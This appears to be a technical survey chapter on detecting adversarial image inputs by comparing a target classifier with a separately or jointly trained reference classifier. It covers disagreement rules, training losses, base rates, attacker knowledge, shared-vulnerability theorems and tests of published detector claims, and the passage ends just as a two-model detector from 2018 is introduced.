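# Independent versus jointly trained reference classifiers for detecting adversarial inputs

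## How a second classifier can reveal an attack, and how it can be trained

An image classifier takes in an array of pixel values and puts out a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can fool them with an adversarial input, which is an input with a small, calculated change that makes a classifier get it wrong. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. One family of defences tries to detect these mistakes by running a second classifier beside the one under attack and raising an alarm when their answers differ. The classifier under attack, whose predictions people use, is called the target classifier, and the second, used only for comparison, is called the reference classifier. An alarm might make a drone return to its base, or make an online service shut out the client who sent the suspect image (Xu, Evans and Qi,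 2017, *Feature Squeezing*).

The method works only if the change that fools the target does not fool the reference in the same way, and that depends a good deal on how the defender trained the reference. A reference trained separately makes its own mistakes on ordinary images, and many of these become false alarms. One trained to match the target's outputs should raise fewer false alarms, but the same attacks may fool it too.

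### Adversarial inputs and perturbation budgets

A neural classifier ends in a softmax step, which turns its raw scores into class probabilities that are nonnegative and add up to one. The label is the class with the largest probability. For an image *x* that the target classifies correctly, Xu and colleagues define an adversarial input *x′* as an image that the target labels differently from *x* and whose distance from *x* is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

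The budget means little unless it specifies a norm, which is a way of measuring distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, usually between 0 and 1. An attack that changes every value by 0.03 has an L∞ size of 0.03 and an L2 size of 0.03 × √3072, or about 1.7. Xu and colleagues measured another attack on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same L∞ size, 0.034, but an L2 size of only 0.29, because most of its changes were far smaller than the largest one.

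### The disagreement rule

The simplest rule flags an input when the target and the reference give it different labels. A finer rule flags an input when the distance between their class probabilities exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose that in a two-class task the target outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the reference outputs (0.6, 0.4). The labels agree, so the label rule does not flag the input. The L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, so a probability rule with τ = 0.5 would flag it.

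Xu and colleagues use the L1 form, whose score runs from 0 to 2. Their detector runs a single network on the image twice, once unaltered and once after a filter has reduced its colours or smoothed it, and compares the two outputs just as it would those of two networks. They set τ using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of those images' scores exceed it. The resulting threshold is 0.0029 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for the large photograph collection ImageNet, so a threshold has to be set for the particular models and data used.

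### Degrees of coupling

Training coupling is how much the reference's training depends on the target. When coupling is loosest, the defender trains the reference on the data and labels alone. The reference can even share the target's architecture, because random starting weights and random data order still make the two networks differ. Two such networks can reach similar accuracy with very different predictions and mistakes, as *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) points out.

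Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained each network ten times and measured how often two runs gave a clean test image different labels. The rate was 5.7% on CIFAR-10, 26.8% on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in a hundred classes) and 15.2% on ImageNet. Under the label rule, each of these disagreements is a false alarm.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, though the disagreement rate could in principle be anywhere from zero to twice the error. They prove that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, when the votes of many runs are well calibrated, which roughly means that a class with 70% of the votes is right 70% of the time. The CIFAR disagreement rates from Bhojanapalli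 and colleagues are close to the networks' errors of 6.0% and 26.7%. On ImageNet, however, their networks were wrong on 24% of images and disagreed on only 15.2%. Accuracy is therefore a fair first estimate of how often two networks agree on clean inputs in the small benchmarks, but it underestimates agreement on ImageNet.

Some of these false alarms are still useful, because they flag images that a network misclassified without any attack. The breakdown that Bhojanapalli and colleagues give implies that a given network misclassifies the image in about 57% of the disagreements on CIFAR-10 and about 70% of those on ImageNet.

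A defender can also train the reference on labels, again without any signal from the target, but design it to represent the input differently. The detector in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares an ordinary softmax classifier with a triplet network, which learns from triples of images to place members of one class close together. Its score is the difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the target's top class. Using such different models is meant to reduce transfer, in which an input made to fool one model also fools another that the attacker did not use. The models will probably also disagree more often on clean inputs because they are less alike.

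In distillation, a student network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a fixed teacher network. If the target is the teacher and the reference is the student, the reference learns from the target without changing it.

The most closely coupled of these arrangements trains both models at once. In *Deep Mutual Learning*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017) start with two untrained networks and give each a loss with one term for the correct labels and another for matching the other network's current probabilities. Their goal was to improve accuracy, not detect attacks. On CIFAR-100, the small network ResNet-32 reached 69.0% accuracy alone, 69.1% as the student of a fixed MobileNet (a somewhat larger network), and 71.1% when the two trained together. MobileNet itself rose from 73.7% to 76.1%. They also note that the networks become somewhat more similar as they learn to mimic each other.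 This doesn't harm accuracy, but it could be a problem for a detector that relies on differences between the networks.

### One loss for the whole range

Most of these arrangements are settings of a single formula:

L = CE(target) + CE(reference) + λ · KL(target ‖ reference)

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class, averaged over the training data. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For target probabilities *t* and reference probabilities *r*, it is the sum over classes *k* of *t*ₖ log(*t*ₖ/*r*ₖ), which is zero when the two sets are identical. In the two-class example above, with the first class correct, the target's cross-entropy is 0.11, the reference's is 0.51 and the KL term is 0.23. Swapping the models changes the KL term to 0.31, so Bhojanapalli and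 colleagues add the two directions together. λ sets the weight given to this matching.

When λ = 0, no term contains both models, so training them side by side in one program is the same as training them separately.

A positive λ pulls the outputs together, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues explain why this should also bring the labels together. They measure a model's confidence by the gap between its largest and second-largest probabilities. Two models can give different labels only where the L1 distance between their outputs exceeds the smaller of their two gaps. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most √(2·KL). If training pushes KL close to zero, the models can therefore disagree only on inputs where at least one of them is nearly undecided. This argument applies to altered inputs as well as clean ones. If matching on clean training data also brings the outputs together on altered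 inputs, it will remove warnings of attacks along with false alarms.

Adding a symmetric KL term reduced disagreement between runs on clean inputs from 5.7% to 4.3% on CIFAR-10, from 26.8% to 17.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 15.2% to 11.5% on ImageNet. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' breakdown, well over four fifths of each drop came from images that the network misclassified. The runs made fewer mistakes, and they agreed more often on the mistakes that remained. These figures compare networks from separate training runs, whereas a detector would compare the two members of one pair. The loss acts directly on the difference within a pair, so that difference should fall at least as much, but this is an inference.

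A very large λ can ruin both models. Two classifiers that give every class the same probability on every input match perfectly but are useless, and a heavy enough matching term pushes training toward such solutions. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of networks on chemistry data with almost exactly this loss, giving each network its own random resample of the data. On a set of about 1,200 molecules, λ = 300 cut label changes between retrained pairs from 16.1% to 5.7% with no loss of accuracy. On an image network pretrained on ImageNet, the same value lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, while λ = 10 preserved it. The largest safe λ depends on the model, so the defender has to find it by checking accuracy on held-out data.

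A negative λ rewards disagreement, but the formula fails as written. KL has no upper limit, so the reference can keep lowering the loss by driving its probability for some wrong class towards zero, without classifying any better. Published versions limit this reward. In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) mix separate training of several networks with training on their combined output, and show that this amounts to subtracting a KL term between the combined output and each network's output. When large networks were trained only on their combined output, one did well and the others classified poorly. A reference that performed like the others would disagree with the target on almost all inputs.

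In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) train five networks to classify clean images correctly. The training penalises agreement only on copies with random noise. The detector flagged only 0.9% of clean MNIST images and 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but it also flagged 30.4% and 39.2% of images with harmless noise. The false positive rate on clean images therefore understates how often such a detector would flag grainy photographs.

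When the defender freezes the target, its cross-entropy is constant and drops out of the loss, leaving CE(reference) + λ · KL(target ‖ reference), which is distillation. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) shows that this kind of distillation is equivalent to training the new model under an explicit limit on how often it may disagree with the old one, so λ acts as a penalty on disagreement. Because the target is fixed, a large λ no longer pulls it towards a useless compromise, but makes the reference approach a copy of the target, including its errors. Joint training also changes the target, so the defender has to deploy a new one.

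### What agreement buys and what it costs

Two numbers describe a pair of models. Clean agreement, *p*, is the share of unaltered inputs on which the models agree, and under the label rule 1 − *p* is the false positive rate. Agreement under attack, *q*, is the share of inputs that fool the target on which the models still agree, so the detector raises no alarm. The defender wants *p* near 1 and *q* near 0. An exact copy of the target has *p* = 1 and *q* = 1, so it never raises an alarm. A flawless reference would have *q* = 0, but a defender who had one would use it as the target. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that detecting these inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly.

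How much a given *p* and *q* are worth depends on how common attacks are. If a share π of all inputs are attacks that fool the target, the share of alarms that are correct is

π(1 − *q*) / [π(1 − *q*) + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)].

Suppose there are a million inputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is such an attack. The values of *p* and *q* below are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| *p* | *q* | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
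|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 900 | 100 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 700 | 300 | 9,990 | 6.5% |

The pair with *p* = 0.95 misses 10% of attacks, and more than 98% of its alarms are false. The pair with *p* = 0.99 has a fifth as many false alarms but misses 30% of attacks. Switching from the second pair to the first catches 200 more attacks and produces about 40,000 more alarms, or about 200 extra alarms to check for each extra attack caught. That may be worthwhile at an airport scanner but unreasonable in a photo app. False alarms outnumber correct ones so heavily because attacks are rare. *TREATED* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2021), which describes a jointly trained text detector, names *p* and *q* and notes the tension between them. For *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.10, its formula gives 94.7% correct alarms because it weights clean and adversarial inputs equally.

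With attacks at 1 in 1,000 and *q* = 0.10, half of all alarms would be correct only if the false positive rate fell to about 0.09%. *VoteAlign* (2026) compares detectors at roughly that rate. In its ImageNet tests, feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, caught 38% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.084%. Xu and colleagues had reported about 85% at a rate near 5%. The models and attacks were different, so the two results do not lie on one curve. By the base-rate formula, about 31% of alarms would be correct at the lower false positive rate and 1.7% at the higher one.

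The threshold complicates any comparison of training methods. Under the probability rule, a defender can increase *p* and *q* together by raising τ, without retraining. A matched reference that raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks may therefore be no better than a separately trained reference with a higher threshold. A fair comparison uses the bypass rate, the share of successful attacks on the target that the detector accepts at a stated false positive rate. Matching is worthwhile if it lowers the bypass rate at the same false positive rate.

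### What the attacker knows

The value of *q* also depends on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), separates what attackers know about the target from what they know about the detector. An uninformed attacker knows the target but not that a detector exists, and so tries to fool only the target. Whether the reference also misclassifies the input depends on whether the attack transfers to it.

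Under the label rule, an attack that transfers to the reference goes undetected only if both models give the same wrong label. If the target labels an altered picture of a cat "truck" and the reference labels it "ship", both are wrong, but the detector still flags the picture. In a task with two classes, each input has only one possible wrong label, so every transfer is also a case of joint fooling, in which a single altered input makes the target wrong and avoids detection.

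An informed attacker knows both models and the detection rule, and aims at joint fooling directly. With *y* for the correct label and *s* for the detector's score, the goal is a single constrained problem:

find *x′* such that target(*x′*) ≠ *y*, subject to *s*(*x′*) < τ and ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, attackers often include the condition on *s* in a weighted sum and follow its gradient. Bagnall and colleagues tried this against their own detector on CIFAR-10, using an iterative attack with full access to the networks. When the attack aimed only to cause errors, the detector flagged 48.8% of the altered images. When the attack also aimed for agreement among the networks, the detector flagged only 27.1%, but the attack caused fewer errors, with the networks classifying 26.4% of the altered images correctly instead of 8.0%.

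A limited-knowledge attacker falls between these two. This attacker knows what kind of detector is in use but has no access to it, so they train a stand-in and rely on their attacks transferring to the real detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods and found that attackers who knew the method could bypass all ten. A bypass rate measured with uninformed attackers is therefore only a lower bound on what informed attackers can achieve, since they can use the same attack or try better ones.

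## Why two classifiers share weaknesses: a linear example and two theorems

To avoid detection, an informed attacker has to fool both models with a single change. For linear classifiers, an exact formula gives the size of the smallest such change, and so how much larger it must be than a change that fools only one model. This difference can vary a good deal, even among reference classifiers that give identical outputs on clean data.

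A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and labels the input by the sign of the total. With only two classes, any change that fools both models gives them the same wrong label, so the label rule does not detect it.

### Three references with identical clean outputs

In an invented task, every clean input is either (1, 0, 0) or (−1, 0, 0), and the sign of the first number determines the class. An attacker can change the other two numbers. The target has weights (1, 3, 0), so it outputs 1 on *x* = (1, 0, 0) and labels it correctly. The weight of 3 on the second number is a stray sensitivity that affects the output only when an attacker changes that number.

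Under the L2 norm, the smallest change that brings a linear output to zero points in the opposite direction to the weight vector. Its size is the output divided by the length of that vector, so here it is 1/√10, or about 0.316. This change moves *x* to (0.9, −0.3, 0), where the target's output is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Any further step in the same direction makes the label wrong. The attack sizes below are those that bring outputs exactly to zero, so a real attack needs a slightly larger change.

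The table compares three references, each of which gives exactly the target's output on both clean inputs.

| Reference weights | Reference output after the smallest attack on the target | Smallest attack on the reference alone | Smallest attack on both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| (1, 0, 3) | 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.426 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The first reference is a copy of the target, so it never raises an alarm. The second has a different stray sensitivity, and the smallest attack on the target barely affects it. An informed attacker can still fool both the target and the second reference by changing *x* by (−0.18, −0.27, −0.27), which is only 35% larger than the attack on the target alone. This change lowers both outputs equally, so a probability rule doesn't detect it either.

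The third reference responds only to the first number. To fool it, the attacker has to reduce that number to zero, at which point the input no longer belongs to either class. This reference protects well because it is a better classifier than the target.

Output matching on clean data cannot distinguish these references, because the KL term is zero for all of them. Gradient training on this data would not change their second and third weights either, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the input it multiplies, and those two inputs are zero on clean data. A reference that starts from the target's weights therefore keeps the target's weakness, while one that starts from random weights keeps a different weakness.

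Real data vary in every direction, so models with different weights give different outputs on clean inputs, and a matching loss can reduce that difference. Suppose the second and third numbers fluctuate independently in clean data, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The outputs of (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) then typically differ by about 0.04. Both outputs stay close to 1 or −1, so the labels still agree and the label rule raises practically no false alarms. A matching loss would still pull the weights together to remove the small difference, which brings almost no benefit on clean inputs and gives the two models the same weakness.

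The final weights depend on how the models are coupled. If the target is fixed, as in distillation, the reference moves to (1, 3, 0), and the smallest change that fools both models shrinks from 0.426 to 0.316. If joint training moves both models equally and nothing else changes, both end at (1, 1.5, 1.5). Fooling either one then takes a change of 0.426, the same size needed to fool both before coupling. The target is now harder to fool, but the detector no longer catches any attack that succeeds. A defender who wants a reference like (1, 0, 0) needs training inputs in which the stray numbers change, such as inputs altered by joint attacks.

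### The cost of fooling both

The general formula takes only a few steps. Scale the two weight vectors to length one and call them *a* and *b*. The output on *x* is then also the distance to the model's decision boundary. Let both models have the same distance *m*, and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between their weights, which equals *a*·*b*. A change *v* reaches both boundaries when *a*·*v* ≤ −*m* and *b*·*v* ≤ −*m*. Adding these conditions gives (*a* + *b*)·*v* ≤ −2*m*. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so *v* must be at least 2*m*/‖*a* + *b*‖ long. Since ‖*a* + *b*‖² = 2 + 2*c*,

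smallest attack on both = *m* · √(2/(1 + *c*)).

A change in the direction opposite to *a* + *b* achieves this minimum. In the example with (1, 0, 3), *m* is 0.316 and *c* is 0.1, which gives 0.426.

An uninformed attacker, who moves only against the target's weights, may also fool the reference by moving further than is needed to fool the target. A step of length *s* against *a* lowers the reference's output by *sc*, so the reference is fooled when *s* reaches *m*/*c*. The next table compares the two attackers, measuring attack size in units of the smallest attack that fools the target.

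| Cosine *c* | Fooling both by pushing against the target alone | Fooling both by aiming at both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.35 |
| 0 | impossible | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | impossible | 2 |
| −0.8 | impossible | 3.16 |

As the weights become less alike, the perturbation that the uninformed attacker needs grows without limit. When *c* is zero or above, the informed attacker needs a perturbation at most 41% larger than one that fools a single model. If the input lies at different distances *m*₁ and *m*₂ from the two models' boundaries, the smallest perturbation that fools both has length at most √(*m*₁² + *m*₂²) for such *c*, which is still at most 41% more than fooling the harder model alone requires.

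The attack needed to fool both models becomes much larger still only if the cosine between their weights is negative. For example, a reference with weights (1, −3, 0) also gives the correct output of 1 on *x*. An attack of size 0.316 fools either model alone, but any change to the second number that lowers one output raises the other. To fool both, the attacker has to change the first number instead, which takes an attack of size 1. There is no particular reason to expect a separately trained reference to have weights opposed to the target's, so the defender would have to train it taking the target into account. The two outputs would also differ more on clean data, typically by 0.06 instead of 0.04 with fluctuations of 0.01.

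*TRS* (2021) describes a method for training ensembles whose members share fewer weaknesses. Its loss penalises the absolute value of the cosine between two models' gradients, so it favours perpendicular gradients and doesn't reward negative cosines. The paper's reason is that exactly opposite gradients would make the models contradict each other rather than just differ.

Under the L∞ norm, even the 41% increase can disappear. The best attack on a linear model moves each value by the full ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the output by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. Suppose the target uses only the first half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and the reference only the second half, with equal L1 norms and equal outputs. Suppose also that changing each value in the first half by 0.03 fools the target. This attack does not transfer, because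 the reference doesn't use those values. But the attacker can change the second half by 0.03 as well, which fools both models at the same L∞ size, although the L2 size grows from about 1.2 to 1.7.

This can happen even when the two models share pixels. For the references (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), an L∞ change of 0.25 is enough to fool either model, and lowering all three pixel values by 0.25 fools both. Fooling both models takes a larger L∞ change than fooling one only where the models use the same pixels with opposite signs, or where one model is harder to fool than the other.

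Adding more references makes the attacker's calculation harder. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) shows that finding an optimal attack on a set of linear classifiers is in general NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data, so no known method solves every such problem efficiently. This difficulty does not arise with one target and one reference.

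### Blocking transfer and resisting joint fooling

A reference blocks transfer if attacks aimed at the target alone do not also fool the reference. It resists joint fooling if no allowed change to the input both makes the target wrong and avoids detection. In the L∞ example with separate pixels, the reference blocks transfer completely but does not resist joint fooling at all.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, describe a similar thought experiment in which two models learn from independent subsets of the input features. Attacks on one model would not transfer to the other, but the researchers expect attacks built on a third model, which uses all the features, to transfer to both. An attacker may therefore be able to fool both models without access to either.

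They also built a case in which both models use the whole image. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks with an L2 size of 4 transferred between them. They then added an artificial clue by giving two central pixels opposite signs in images of 3s and the same sign in images of 7s. The quadratic model could use this clue because it multiplies pixels together, while the linear model could not. Each model was still easy to fool, but the attacks no longer transferred. To fool both, an attacker had to combine the changes that fooled each one, much like the joint attack on (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3).

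Measurements on larger networks show that a low transfer rate can be misleading. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier with changes of at most 4/255 per pixel value. A basic iterative attack fooled it on every image but fooled three networks of other designs on an average of 2.8% of images. An attack designed to transfer raised that average to 14.3%, and to 71.9% when the limit was 16/255. All these attacks used only the first network, so the figures don't measure how well a detector would resist an attacker who targeted both classifiers.

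The results on targeted attacks are more relevant to the label rule, since a targeted attack succeeds only if it produces one particular wrong label. The best method made the other networks give the chosen label on 11.7% of images at 16/255 and 0.3% at 4/255. With a thousand classes, two models can easily give different wrong labels, which helps the detector against uninformed attackers.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) warns that a low transfer rate between classifiers that recognise faked images does not necessarily mean that the model under test is robust. The low rate may come from a poor match between that model and the one used to build the attack. Transfer was also strongly associated with shared pretraining. A target and a reference that start from the same pretrained network may therefore share weaknesses even if they are trained separately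 on the final task, just as copied starting weights preserved the stray sensitivity in the linear example.

Neural networks are not linear, so the cosine formula describes them only over small distances. For each model, the role of the weights falls to the gradient of its loss, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. *TRS* extends the same geometry to curved models. It bounds the probability that both models label a clean input correctly and then both give the attacker's chosen label:

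probability ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / [ℓ − ε*B*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − βε²].

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean data, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives to the attacker's label before the attack. *B* limits the size of the gradients, and *S* is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. β limits how quickly the gradients change as the input moves, so a small β means a smooth model. The bound applies only when ε is small enough to keep the denominator positive. The square root is the inverse of the factor in the linear formula, because no single direction can align well with two dissimilar gradients. Replacing identical gradients with perpendicular ones lowers the factor in parentheses from 2 to 1.71. This gain is modest, and a large β can easily cancel it.

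The experiments in *TRS* support this. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack with an L∞ size of 0.02, but 0% against an iterative attack of half that size. The iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can follow a curved surface to an input that all the members misclassify. An ensemble trained for both perpendicular gradients and smoothness kept 50.5% accuracy against the same iterative attack. These figures are accuracies of ensemble predictions, not detection rates, but they suggest that a reference whose gradients merely look different at clean inputs may offer little protection against an informed attacker.

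### What clean agreement guarantees

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) prove in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that any two accurate linear classifiers share a direction that fools both. Their argument uses the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the training inputs. Its weight vector is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a nonnegative number and by the sign of its class. This vector therefore has a positive dot product with the weight vector of any other linear classifier that labels those inputs correctly. Moving an input against the max-margin weights lowers the score for the correct class in every such classifier, and a large enough step causes all of them to misclassify the input.

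They extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate samples from the same source. If each sample has *n* inputs and each model labels most of its own sample correctly and with confidence, then with probability at least 1 − 4/*n*², moving inputs in a single direction fools both models on a large part of the two samples. Independent training does not prevent this, but the theorem does not limit how far the inputs must move. In the linear example, the max-margin classifier has weights (1, 0, 0), and the shared direction is the feature that actually determines the class. Fooling the models along that direction takes a step of length 1, however fragile they are.

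Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove a result that does limit the size of the change and applies to any classifier. They assume that a generator produces each image from a list of random numbers *z*, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that the generator is smooth, so moving *z* by a distance *t* changes the image by at most ω(*t*). They also assume that the two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images, where δ corresponds to 1 − *p* under the label rule, and that for every class, the share of images the first classifier puts in that class, plus δ, is at most one half.

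Under these assumptions, the share of images for which a single change of size at most η = ω(*t*) alters both classifiers' labels is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−*t*²/2) − 2δ.

The proof uses a fact about normal distributions in any number of dimensions: if a region contains at least half of the probability, most of the remaining probability lies close to it. For each class, the proof applies this fact to the region where neither model gives that label. This region contains at least half of the probability by the last assumption, so most images that both models put in the class are a short step away from it, and taking that step changes both labels. The argument must exclude images on which the models already disagree. The bound subtracts 2δ because each of these images counts twice, once for the class each model gives it.

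Suppose the generator changes the image by at most *L* for each unit that *z* moves, and allow a change of 2*L*, so that *t* = 2. The exponential term is then 0.17. With δ = 0.06, roughly the false-alarm rate measured for separately trained CIFAR-10 networks, the theorem guarantees a shared change for at least 71% of images. Cutting δ to 0.01 raises the guarantee to 81%. If the allowed change is only *L*, the guarantees are 12% and 22%. In both cases, lowering the false-alarm rate by five percentage points raises the guaranteed share by ten.

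This does not prove that matching makes attacks easier, because the theorem gives only a lower bound and the true share may be near 100% for both values of δ. The three references in the linear example all have δ = 0, so a bound that depends on the pair only through δ is the same for all three, even though the perturbations needed to fool both models have sizes 0.316, 0.426 and 1.

The theorem also does not show whether the two models give the same new label. If the labels differ, the detector still raises an alarm. Fawzi and colleagues do not address this, but their proof can be extended to cover it by replacing the region where neither model gives the original label with the region where both give the same other label. This region also contains at least half of the probability. With *K* classes and κ for the exponential term, the guaranteed share becomes 1 − κ − δ − (*K* − 1)κδ. For ten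 classes and *t* = 2, this is 68% when δ = 0.06 and 81% when δ = 0.01, and the label rule now raises no alarm.

A more serious limitation is that a changed label need not be wrong. The step in the proof ends at another generated image, which may belong to the new class. The theorem holds even for two flawless classifiers, whose labels change only when the content does. It also concerns much larger changes than real attacks need. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding bound for one classifier predicts that a change of at most 10% of an image's norm can alter the label of a quarter of images. For two ordinary networks, a change of only about 0.02% was enough. The theorem is therefore little help in determining whether two networks share a weakness at the perturbation sizes attackers use.

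*TRS* has another result linking clean agreement to agreement under attack, this one without a generator. If an attack changes the probability of any set of inputs by at most ρ, the models disagree on at most 1 − *p* + ρ of the attacked inputs. With *p* = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, the detector would flag no more than 11% of them. But adversarial inputs as a group can differ greatly from clean ones, even when the change to each input is small. If a detector flags 60% of attacked inputs and 1% of clean ones, ρ must be at least 0.59. High clean agreement therefore prevents detection only when the attacked inputs are statistically similar to clean ones.

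### Turning a detector into a classifier

The second theorem applies however the classifiers are trained. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, by Florian Tramèr, shows how to turn any detector that resists informed attackers into a classifier that resists attacks of half the size. Here, a detector either labels an input or rejects it. A target and reference classifier form a detector if the pair gives the target's label when the two agree and rejects the input when they disagree.

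The detector is robust at distance ε on an input *x* if it gives *x* the correct label and, for every altered input within ε of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Rejecting the clean input counts as a failure, which rules out a detector that rejects everything. The new classifier handles a possibly altered input *x′* as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x′*. If it gives a label, use that label.
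2. If it rejects *x′*, search all inputs within ε/2 of *x′* for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to *x′*. If the detector accepts *x′*, the label is correct because *x′* is within ε of *x*. If the detector rejects *x′*, the search must succeed because the clean input *x* is within ε/2 of *x′* and the detector accepts *x*. The search may find another accepted input first, but that input is within ε/2 of *x′* and therefore within ε of *x*, so its label is also correct. The new classifier is therefore correct on every attack up to ε/2 wherever the detector was robust up to ε. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

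An attack of size 0.316 fools either model in the fragile pair (1, 3, 0) and (1, −3, 0), but the pair as a detector is robust to changes of just under 1. The construction turns this detector into a classifier that is robust to changes of nearly 0.5, which is better than either model alone. For the pair (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), the detector is robust to changes of 0.426, but the construction guarantees a classifier robust only to 0.213, less than the target's own 0.316. So a detector that is robust to somewhat larger changes than its target does not necessarily imply that a better classifier exists, but a detector that withstands informed attacks more than twice as large as the best classifier can handle does.

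The new classifier is usually impractical because a neural network offers no efficient way to search every input within ε/2. But it needs no more training data, and Tramèr argues that data, more than computing time, seems to limit how robust classifiers can become. If that is right, a detector's claimed robustness is suspicious when it implies a classifier more robust than any existing one, even if that classifier would be too slow to use.

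Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This again takes a lot of computation, and the detector raises false alarms on clean inputs near a decision boundary. If the classifier withstands attacks on 66% of images, the detector is only guaranteed to accept and correctly label 66% of clean images.

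### Checking a claim about a detector

The theorem gives a quick test for published detection results. The first step is to subtract three numbers from 100%: the false positive rate, the share of attacks that the detector misses, and the target's error on clean inputs. The result, which equals *p* − *q* minus the clean error, is a conservative estimate of the share of inputs on which the detector is robust, since the subtraction may count some failures twice. The second step is to compare this estimate with the accuracy of the best known robust classifier against attacks half as large, under the same norm. If the estimate is much higher, either the detector implies an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification, or the attacks used to test it were too weak.

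A CIFAR-10 detector with *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.10 and a clean error of 5%, tested at an L∞ size of 8/255, would be robust on at least 80% of images. This implies a classifier with 80% accuracy at 4/255. The best result that Tramèr cites for a classifier trained without extra data was about 79%, so these modest-looking values from the first table of *p* and *q* would have matched the record. The implication holds only if *q* was measured under the strongest possible informed attack, not against uninformed attackers.

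Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any then known. One detector was reported to be robust on 75% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 size of 2.9. At half that size, 1.45, the best classifier was robust on 30%. The results for feature squeezing implied a classifier robust on 67% of ImageNet images at an L2 size of 0.5, where the best classifier reached 54%. Such gaps arose mainly because most of the evaluations used fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Those evaluations may have measured blocked transfer correctly, but they did not measure resistance to joint fooling.

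Some designers tested their detectors with attacks aimed at them and still reported implausible results. One MNIST detector reportedly missed at most 5% of such attacks at an L2 size of 8.9, with a false positive rate of up to 20%. That size is much greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed to make changes this large could replace one digit with another. Attacking both models does not guarantee a strong test if the search for a joint attack is poor.

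The predicted factor of two fits well for certified defences, whose robustness is proven mathematically and so can't be overestimated by testing with weak attacks. One certified CIFAR-10 detector was robust on 37% of images at a perturbation size of 8/255, and a certified classifier was robust on 39% at 4/255. When both perturbation sizes were doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%.

A detector that passes the test may still not work, since the robustness claimed for a weak detector may also be modest. The test also requires a distance measure in which two steps of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual norms meet this requirement, but the size of a sticker-like patch, usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not, so the theorem can't be used to compare detectors of such patches with classifiers.

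## Two networks trained separately on the same labels

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) tested the least coupled kind of reference, a separately trained network, in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*. They used two networks with different architectures for each dataset, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Monteiro and colleagues' two-model detector

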